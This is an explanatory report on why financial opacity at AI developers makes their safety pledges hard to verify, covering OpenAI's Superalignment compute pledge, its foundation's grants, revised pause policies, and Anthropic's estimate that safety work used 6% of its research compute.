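# Why financial opacity at AI developers undermines confidence in their safety commitments

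## What would an outsider need to see to check a safety promise?

The developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, promise to work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. Some of these promises concern resources, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of the computing power it had then secured. Others concern conduct, such as testing a model before release. Investors, regulators, journalists and voters mostly learn about progress on these promises from the companies that made them. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote of its progress toward its charter that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". It is harder to say what evidence outsiders would need instead.

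### What AI developers spend money on

An AI developer's biggest cost is compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. Specialized chips in data centers supply it, and engineers measure it in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or in money. Training a model takes a great deal of compute. So do the experiments that come before training and serving customers, since every answer a model gives requires more computation. Developers also pay researchers and engineers, buy or commission data, and spend on sales.

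Company accounts group these costs in ways that don't help someone looking for safety work. The blogger Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's 2025 figures and reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that costs totaled $34 billion: $19.18 billion for research and development, $7.5 billion for "cost of revenue" (roughly, what it takes to deliver the product), $5.73 billion for sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion for administration. Compute is spread across several of those categories. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft, its big cloud supplier, were $17.2 billion, about half the total, including $10.59 billion under research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue.

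Anthropic uses a different layout, with one line for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this line was $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, a little over half of operating costs. Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that it covers both training new models and answering customers. Outsiders can't separate a safety team's salaries and chip-hours from the other spending in broad lines like these.

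Financial opacity matters much more for some safety promises than for others. A spending pledge is a public promise to devote a stated amount or share of money, staff or compute to safety. A policy commitment is a promise about conduct that names no budget, and outsiders can often check one without seeing any accounts. For example, Google had publicly committed to releasing model cards, which describe a model and how it performed in tests. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) recounts that British lawmakers noticed when the card for Google's Gemini 2.5 model came out very late. Anyone could see that the card was missing, but only a company's own staff can see whether it has moved a tenth of its chips to safety research.

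A commitment can also be legally binding without specifying how much money must be spent on it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against a public benefit purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. That purpose sets no spending amount, so no figure in the accounts could by itself show a breach.

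### Audited, reviewed and leaked figures

Outside accountants check some financial figures more thoroughly than others. In an audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's financial statements against accounting standards, tests a sample of the records behind them, and gives an opinion on whether the statements present the company's finances fairly. In a review, the accountant questions management and looks for numbers that don't fit, but does little testing of the records. Companies commonly get an audit once a year and, at most, a review for the quarters in between.

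*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) describes a filing that combines Anthropic's first public audited annual accounts with unaudited results for the first nine months of 2026. "Unaudited" is the normal label for interim figures and doesn't rule out an auditor's review. The SEC doesn't vouch for the filing, whose cover carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

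An auditor's opinion covers the financial statements that accounting standards require, and those standards don't require a separate line for AI safety spending. A company could announce that it spends 10% on safety and publish accounts with a clean audit opinion, but that opinion wouldn't cover the 10% figure.

Private companies in the United States generally don't have to publish accounts, but their investors and lenders often insist on an audit, so unpublished accounts may still have been audited. The OpenAI figures above came from unpublished audited documents, which the Financial Times independently verified, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026).

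Leaks are a poor substitute for disclosure. Zitron had the leaked documents but could not explain why OpenAI had assigned $3.74 billion of its 2024 loss to "noncontrolling members capital", and he declined to guess. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, wrote of the leak that "it's hard to know what to think."

Some leaks turn out to be accurate. Anthropic told investors that it had taken in $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and expected $10.9 billion in the second, with an operating profit of $559 million. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a commentary on an investor site, relays those numbers from The Wall Street Journal. The public filing in October put revenue for the half-year at $16.286 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts second-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion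 and operating profit at $974 million, which leaves about $4.7 billion in revenue for the first quarter. The leaked first-quarter figure was therefore nearly right, and the second-quarter forecast was too low. Outsiders couldn't know this until late October, although the SEC had held a confidential draft of the filing since June 1, the day Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted one.

Even good numbers need careful reading. Someone who saw only Anthropic's net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026 might expect the company to cut everything it could, but its operating loss, which measures the business itself, was $1.3 billion. Strauss and O'Reilly trace $94.3 billion of the net loss to convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) and similar contracts. As the company's valuation rose, the shares it owed became worth more, and accounting rules count that increase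 as a loss although no cash leaves the company.

### Four conditions for a checkable pledge

Imagine a developer called Larch, which announces: "We will devote 10% of our compute to safety." It sounds exact. To check it, an outsider needs:

1. a defined category, so that everyone knows what counts as safety;
2. a stated denominator and period (10% of what, and over how long);
3. records that someone outside the company can inspect;
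4. a consequence if Larch falls short.

Any one of these can be missing while the other three are in place.

An outsider would need to see what the developer counts as safety work. Suppose Larch promises 10% of its compute to safety, opens its records, and agrees to a fine if it falls short, but never defines safety. It could then count the compute used to train its chatbot to follow instructions more reliably, which arguably makes the chatbot safer but also helps it sell. Inspectors could truthfully report that Larch kept its promise even if it hadn't funded a single study of dangerous behavior.

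Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) faced the same difficulty in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, which considers how regulators should count the resources that go into a model. They wanted developers to be able to exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data or testing for national security risks. They concede that no clean line separates this work from work that makes models more capable, and that "safetywashing", passing off capability work as safety work, is widespread. They propose that developers justify each exemption in writing, in a form an auditor can examine. For a spending pledge, the word "only" is probably too strict, since plenty of serious safety research also makes models more useful, but a looser definition lets in product work. Larch could defend either definition, provided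 it chose one before it started counting.

An outsider needs to know what a promised percentage is a share of and what period it covers. Suppose Larch runs 100,000 chips, of which 60,000 serve customers and 40,000 do research and training. Ten percent is 10,000 chips if it applies to the whole fleet, or 4,000 if it applies only to research and training. If Larch meant 10% of the chips it had on the day of the announcement, and its fleet later grows to 500,000, it can still keep the promise with 10,000 chips, which are then 2% of the total. The promise could also mean 10% every year, 10% on average over a decade, or 10% in one good month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a share of AI research and development compute over about a week, July 13–20.

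Safety's share of spending can also differ from its share of chip-hours. Casper and colleagues note that data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap and uses a lot. A safety team that mainly pays human experts to probe models might therefore take a large share of the budget and very little compute. Accounting methods can also change the share of spending. Anthropic used to buy most of its compute as a cloud service and record the expense as capacity became available; Strauss and O'Reilly describe a shift toward leasing equipment, which accountants treat more like an investment, with the cost spread over time. After such a change, safety's share of yearly expenses could rise or fall even if the developer used its chips exactly as before. A pledge stated as a share of revenue would need to specify gross or net, because if a customer pays $100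 through a partner that keeps $20, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $80.

An outsider would also need to see what a developer leaves out of its total. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the direct development cost of its V3 model at under $6 million. Casper and colleagues object that this figure excluded the cost of a stronger model from which V3 had learned. Larch could likewise leave failed training runs out of its total to make safety work look like a larger share of it.

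Suppose Larch defines every term, accepts the fine, and a year later posts "10.3%" on its blog. To check whether that figure is right, an outsider would need to see the logs of which teams' jobs ran on which chips and for how long, and how Larch labeled those jobs. Casper and colleagues propose itemized reports that an auditor can examine. They accept estimates, as financial accountants do, but want the reports to include the reasoning behind each one. An auditor or regulator could read the logs in confidence and publish a verdict, much as auditors read contracts that shareholders never see.

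Developers do not yet disclose this much. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their flagship models, 13 companies averaged 40 out of 100. Stanford HAI lists training compute among four topics on which the whole industry is opaque, so outsiders often know neither the total nor the share used for safety. Anthropic published some figures on how it allocates compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such metrics. That would meet much of this condition, once the evaluators are in place and free to report what they find.

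Finally, outsiders need to see that breaking the pledge would have a consequence. Suppose Larch meets every other condition, and inspectors report that safety got 3%. Larch replies that its priorities changed, and nothing further happens. Strictly speaking, the outsiders have checked the pledge, but they had little reason to rely on it before the result came in.

### Cheap talk and credible commitment

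Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements the speaker can make and abandon without losing anything. A commitment is credible when the speaker would lose something by breaking it. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies this idea to AI policy: a pledge can signal real intent when backing down would bring political, reputational or financial losses. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* explains that the signal works because those who care less about an issue won't accept such losses.

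Suppose keeping the pledge costs Larch $1 billion, and announcing it brings goodwill worth $300 million through easier hiring and friendlier regulators. If Larch doesn't care about safety and faces no penalty for breaking the pledge, its best move is to announce it and spend nothing. If Larch does care, it would spend the $1 billion anyway, so it also gains by announcing. Since Larch makes the same announcement in both cases, listeners can't tell from it whether Larch will keep the pledge.

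With a $500 million penalty for falling short, a Larch that is indifferent to safety loses money by announcing a commitment, $200 million if it breaks the commitment and $700 million if it keeps it, so it stays quiet. A Larch that cares about safety still announces, so outsiders can now infer from the announcement that it cares.

The penalty only works if somebody detects the shortfall. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected penalty drops to $100 million, and the empty promise is worth $200 million again. Missing records or a vague definition can therefore make a seemingly severe penalty ineffective. The example also slightly overstates how well penalties work, because a sincere company might refuse one if it can't predict how much compute useful safety research will need in three years. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

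### Two different claims about financial opacity

People who worry about the finances of AI developers tend to claim both that financial opacity makes safety pledges hard to check and that the finances it hides make cuts to safety likely.

A developer can be secretive without being under financial pressure, or the reverse. If Larch were very profitable but kept its logs secret, nobody could confirm the 10%, though nobody would have a financial reason to expect cuts either. If it were short of cash but let inspectors read its logs every month, outsiders could see the safety share shrink.

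The pressure claim depends on what a developer owes and what it can stop paying. Much of the concern is about non-cancellable commitments, which a company must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic, which typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, to an airline leasing planes it may not fill. Kahn (2026) argues in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's commitments could squeeze margins if demand slows, and that its customers are free to leave. Nolan puts the total at about $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. In a squeeze, managers can still cut research, though Lorica thinks this might lift margins for a while but give competitors an opening. That risk is a reason to protect capabilities research, which makes models more able, but it protects safety research only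 as far as customers notice the difference. Nolan also reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so a squeeze is possible but not happening now.

The verification claim also needs to be split, because a company can disclose its finances without disclosing its safety spending, and the reverse. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, published accounts in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to ask Anthropic for more, including what it pays each cloud partner and how much of its contracted capacity is in use. An investor who got all of that would understand the company's margins far better but still wouldn't know how many chip-hours went to safety research. A private company could keep its accounts secret and still let an evaluator verify that number and publish it.

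## What have AI developers promised to spend on safety, and did they keep the promises?

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known spending pledge in AI. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to finding ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It was setting up a research team for this problem, called Superalignment, to be led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*, 2023).

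### What happened to the 20%

The team lasted about ten months. In mid-May 2024, Sutskever left OpenAI, Leike resigned days later, and the company disbanded the group of about 25 and reassigned those who remained. Goldman (2024), writing in Fortune, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would merge the team into its wider research. Explaining his departure on X, Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

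Four days after those posts, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received the promised compute. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it got far less than 20% through OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that arise between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned the team down. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

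All of these sources were anonymous, and they had reason to be. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back vested equity (shares already earned) from former employees who criticized it. Sam Altman, the CEO, said that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing the paperwork.

Other accounts are consistent with Leike's complaint. OODA Loop, a news site, reports a team member's statement that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarizes a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1–2% of compute. Some of these reports may rely on the same people, but Leike complained under his own name.

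Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with Sutskever's vote and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which would mean the boardroom fight doesn't fully explain the shortage.

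OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike on X and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work about future ones. A group of US senators later asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

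Altman's promise differed from OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which committed compute to superintelligence alignment. OpenAI had described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of ChatGPT. Under Altman's wording, the company could count all of that existing work toward the 20%.

### How much compute did OpenAI owe?

One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

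Suppose the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. Suppose also that the fleet then grew tenfold, supplying 100, 215, 464 and 1,000 units in the four years of the pledge. The possible readings come out like this:

| Reading | Owed in year 1 | Owed in year 4 | Four-year total | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the whole fleet, every year | 20 | 200 | 356 | 20% |
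| 20% of the 2023 stock, every year | 20 | 20 | 80 | 4.5% |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.1% |
| 20 units in total, mostly in year 4 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.1% |

By the fourth year, 20 units are 2% of the fleet and 5 units are 0.5%. The words "secured to date" rule out reading the promise as 20% of the whole fleet, but the mistake is easy to make. OODA Loop, for example, describes the promise simply as 20% of the company's compute. Even without the whole-fleet reading, the largest reading is four times the smallest.

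How much the leaks prove also depends on the figures in the table. If the team got 1–2% of a 100-unit fleet, it received one or two units a year, which is too little under any schedule that spreads the compute evenly across years. If the fleet had already tripled, the same percentage would be three to six units, which might satisfy a promise of five a year. Kahn's sources said the team never got anything close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. That is strong evidence against OpenAI if it owed 20 units a year, but much weaker if it owed 20 units in total, because then it didn't have to deliver 20% in the first year.

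The wording protects OpenAI in other ways too. The company pledged the compute to a problem rather than to the Superalignment team, and it expected "many teams" to contribute, so other teams' work may count. The four years also don't end until July 2027. There is good evidence that OpenAI didn't give the Superalignment team the compute its members expected. But outsiders can't determine whether it broke the promise as written, and without records they won't be able to in 2027 either.

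However, it is hard to believe that the company planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year. It would have had little reason to hide that plan from the team that would use the compute, or to disband the team in the first year.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

OpenAI's largest pledge since then came from its charitable arm, the OpenAI Foundation. A restructuring in October 2025 left this nonprofit in control of the business and with a large stake in it. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), announced that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "technical solutions to AI resilience". He didn't say how the money would be divided between them or set a deadline. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) notes that in December the Foundation still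 hadn't said how fast it would grant the money. In June 2026 the Foundation's head of AI resilience, Zaremba, wrote only that the $25 billion would come "in the years ahead" (*Resilience in the age of AI*).

Zaremba lists four initial areas for AI resilience: defense against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for critical systems, the effects of AI on young people, and AI model safety. Only model safety clearly matches what most people mean by AI safety research. It includes independent testing of models, stronger industry standards, and basic research on preventing or detecting dangerous behavior. If the $25 billion were split evenly between medicine and AI resilience, and the resilience half evenly among the four areas, model safety would get about $3.1 billion. The Foundation has not promised to divide the money this way, and it could keep its $25 billion commitment while spending nearly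 all of it on medicine.

The Foundation has made a quick start on a smaller promise. In March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across health, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. In all of 2025 it gave about $41 million. Even so, at $1 billion a year the full commitment would take 25 years.

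The share of this money that goes to safety is harder to track. In June the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants across all four areas. Sources, a technology newsletter, puts the Foundation's other programs at $100 million for Alzheimer's disease and $250 million for research on "economic futures". Zaremba wrote that the Foundation would publish the resilience grants soon. At the start of October, the AI resilience link on the OpenAI Foundation's home page still led to his June essay.

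Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing reported by the New York Times and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The $25 billion pledge was 15% of that stake. If OpenAI lost half its value, the pledge would equal 30% of the stake, and after an 85% fall it would equal all of it. The Foundation also needs a way to turn shares into cash before it can pay most of the grants.

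Taylor presents this link as an advantage, since the charity will have more to give if the company does well. The drawback is that a fund for independent testing of AI models depends on the commercial success of a company whose models need testing.

### Smaller funds and the pledges of 2026

Developers have a better record with small grants to outside researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and in late 2023 joined with philanthropic partners to create an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The fund has since made at least two rounds of grants. For the later round, it chose from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The companies did create the fund they announced, but its whole budget is about 0.05% of what OpenAI alone spent on research and development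 in 2025.

In February 2026, OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the British government's AI Security Institute created (Business Today, 2026). The institute records the contribution as £5.6 million of a £27 million total, and announced the fund's first 60 grantees. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the earlier backers.

A pledge like this is easy to check because it names a sum and a recipient, and the recipient is a public body that can report whether the money came. Most safety work at the developers has no outside recipient. OpenAI wrote, when explaining its grant, that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do research that needs access to the most advanced models and a lot of compute. Outsiders have no comparable way to follow that internal work.

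Larger pledges followed in the autumn. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a $1 billion OpenAI program that offers operators of essential services AI tools, training and technical help, starting in the United States. The $1 billion is the value of subsidized access to OpenAI's own products, according to The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026).

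A sum pledged as free access to AI tools is hard to compare with cash. If a subscription sells for $100 and costs $40 to provide, giving it away could count as $100 or $40 of help. Some of the hospitals and utilities that try the tools may also pay for them later. The program could still prevent a lot of damage, but it pays for defense against AI-enabled attacks, not for research on making the models themselves safer.

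*Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, October 2026) reports a pledge that might become very large. "Public benefit" is broader than safety, so this pledge too can't count as a safety budget unless Anthropic sets part of it aside for safety. As with the OpenAI Foundation, the amount will depend on the company's share price.

### The call for one third

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed a benchmark for these sums in May 2024. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, they called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research lagged far behind, making up an estimated 1–3% of AI publications.

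A third of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 would have been about $6.4 billion. No major developer has publicly adopted the one-third target. The closest public comparison is Anthropic's estimate, reported by EconoTimes, that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute during one week in July 2026.

Requiring a fixed share for safety has drawbacks. Good safety researchers are scarce, and a company that had to triple its safety budget in a year might waste much of the increase or relabel existing projects. The phrase "safety and ethical use" is also loose enough to include content filters and privacy work. But the required spending would grow with the company, unlike a promise based on the compute it had in July 2023.

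### Promises to pause

Policy commitments are easier to track than spending commitments because companies publish them and outsiders can compare versions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous abilities. The company kept this commitment, at some cost, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

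The original policy also committed Anthropic to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay development in some circumstances, mainly if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

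Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It also said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. The company added new commitments, including a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

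Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, calls the change a downgrade made "under competitive pressure". Anthropic more or less concedes the competitive part in its first reason, but how much of the pressure was financial remains unclear. Anthropic made the change openly, publishing the new text and its reasons, but anyone who had relied on the old promise still lost it.

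Other developers have moved in the same direction. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, published its latest grades for nine developers in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. Its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds. Some of the companies had made their pledges conditional on what competitors do. Such a pledge may constrain a company very little when several rivals are close together, because one of them will usually be pressing ahead.

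Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, the same as in the previous edition. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, Google DeepMind stayed at C, and Meta rose from D to D+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. In the existential safety category, which concerns the risk of losing control of very capable systems, no company scored above D+.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers scored 37 indicators, using mostly public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. A developer that does good work in private will therefore score badly. Several reviewers are known for warning about advanced AI, and Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that release models for others to adapt. These are fair reasons to be careful with the letter grades, but they matter less for the finding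 on pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies. None of the six categories covers spending, so the grades can't show whether safety budgets rose or fell.

A month later, OpenAI did pause some of its most advanced training and introduced new safety monitoring that needs about 20% more compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic saw no need to pause. Voss links OpenAI's pause to a "Critical" rating for its GPT-6 Astra model under the company's own safety policy. If that account is right, the policy made OpenAI delay valuable work even though it by then had an exception for rivals' behavior.

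In September, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at the US government's AI testing center, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on the committee that oversees safety practices across the company. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord, which *AISN #83* describes as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It is too early to judge whether the companies will keep them.

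Clear breaches are rarer than revisions. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 comes closest to one.

### Less testing time and closed teams

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had several months, and one told the paper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is plausible for tests a computer can run and score, but less so for the slow probing that found problems in GPT-4.

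The shorter schedule probably didn't break a promise. Developers have generally promised to test models before release without saying for how long, so a company can cut testing from months to days and still comply. Outsiders can't tell whether safety suffered without knowing what the testers did with the time.

Team closures are just as hard to interpret. After closing its Superalignment team, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. That team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people. In February 2026 the company also broke up its small Mission Alignment team. OpenAI had never promised to keep any of these teams permanently, and it moved many of their members to other work. Researchers spread across product groups might even have more influence on what the company releases, though their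 time would be less protected from launch deadlines.

Departures are stronger evidence, because a researcher who leaves can't do safety work at the company under another title. Fortune (2024) named eight who left OpenAI in the months around the team's end, including cofounder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, told the magazine that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and his count covers only one company in one year. OpenAI may have hired replacements since, but confirming that would require a headcount over several years with a consistent definition of who works on safety.

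## How much do AI developers spend on safety now?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development during one week in July. The estimate excludes salaries and the chips that serve customers. Outsiders comparing Anthropic with its rivals mostly have to rely on counts of people and papers, which can be badly wrong.

### Anthropic's 6%

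Anthropic published the compute estimate, which covers July 13 to 20, on September 17. It was one of three measurements meant to show the public how fast AI development is moving. The other two were how much of the company's research is done by AI systems themselves and how well the company oversees its AI agents (systems that work through tasks with little human direction).

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says that Anthropic's estimate of safety's share of compute excludes research that makes models both safer and more capable. The estimate also excludes the compute that runs safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic therefore calls it conservative. The company also cautions that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a leading model, so safety's share of compute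 isn't its share of the company's effort.

Both omissions lower the figure, and a company that only wanted to look good would have counted the omitted items. But the figure depends on how Anthropic labeled each job, and outsiders can't tell whether they would classify everything in the 6% as safety work.

Reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to EconoTimes, AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute that week. IT之家 reports that safety took about 12% of the compute within AI-driven research, twice its share of all research compute. EconoTimes' version fits better with one use Anthropic discussed for such figures, limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, because such a limit requires knowing the agents' share. If IT之家 is right, AI-driven research used at most about half of all research compute, because 12% of half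 is already the full 6% that went to safety.

The 26% in IT之家's headline is the proportion of Anthropic's AI research work that its model Claude led in August, which is different from both versions of the 12%. To measure this, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then examined how each kind of task is done, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. A share of tasks can be very different from a share of compute, since one large training run can use more chips than thousands of small coding jobs.

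One week is also a short time to measure research, because developers run big training jobs for weeks or months and then stop. Suppose a company's safety researchers use 6 units of compute every week. In a week when all research takes 100 units, their share is 6%. If a big training run brings the total to 200, their share drops to 3%, even though they use as much compute as before. Outsiders can't tell from the dates alone whether Anthropic measured a week with a big training run. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together, as its CEO, Dario Amodei, has urged.

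Turning the 6% into dollars takes some guesswork. Anthropic's accounts list $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that figure includes the cost of serving customers. Assuming the July share held for the whole half-year, safety research used about $215 million of compute if 40% of the total went to research, or about $430 million if 80% did. Neither estimate includes safety researchers' pay or the cost of running the classifiers.

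Anthropic made the measurements itself and described them as prototypes. It said that comparing developers would require a common method and independent verification. It has promised to bring in outside evaluators and plans to give them about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had begun working with them.

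An outside review from the same month by METR, a research group that tests advanced AI models, gives some idea of how such checks might go. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not how the company divides its compute. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that most of this evidence was redacted, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

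Checking the 6% figure might require fewer redactions. The percentage itself is of little use to rivals, though a list of the jobs behind it could reveal what Anthropic is working on.

### What other developers have published

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a different kind of measurement, the company's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and a lower loss means the model has learned to predict that text better. Pachocki proposed that each developer set limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

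In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve. He noted that developers rarely share this kind of data. The exchange suggests that a company will sometimes disclose a secret if a rival does so first. But a loss curve tracks how capable models are becoming, so OpenAI's could look the same even if the company closed all its safety teams.

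OpenAI's figure for its new safety monitoring is closer to a spending number. The monitoring takes about 20% extra compute, or about a sixth of the combined total. OpenAI and Anthropic shouldn't be ranked on these numbers, because Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, while OpenAI's monitoring covers models that are already running or in training.

Even if outsiders knew exactly how many chips Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI use for safety, they couldn't calculate the share without also knowing each developer's total. Company accounts are little help, because the research expense of a company like Google or Meta also includes spending on products unrelated to advanced AI models.

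Developers can also volunteer information to the people who grade them. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invited companies to "showcase additional information" about how they manage risks, and told them that its expert reviewers would consider the answers. This can bring out good practices that a company hadn't publicized, but a company that was shrinking its safety budget would have no reason to mention it.

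### Counting people and papers

Outsiders can estimate a company's safety staffing by counting the people who work on safety, using its website, professional networking profiles and the author lists of papers, and dividing by the number of employees. The hard part is deciding whom to count. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 1,000 of them researchers. A hundred researchers have "safety" or "alignment" in their job titles, and another 150 employees test models or build misuse filters. Safety staff are 2% of the company if only the job titles count and 5% if the testers and filter builders count too. The hundred with the titles are also 10% of the researchers, so headlines about the same company could report 2%, 5% or 10%.

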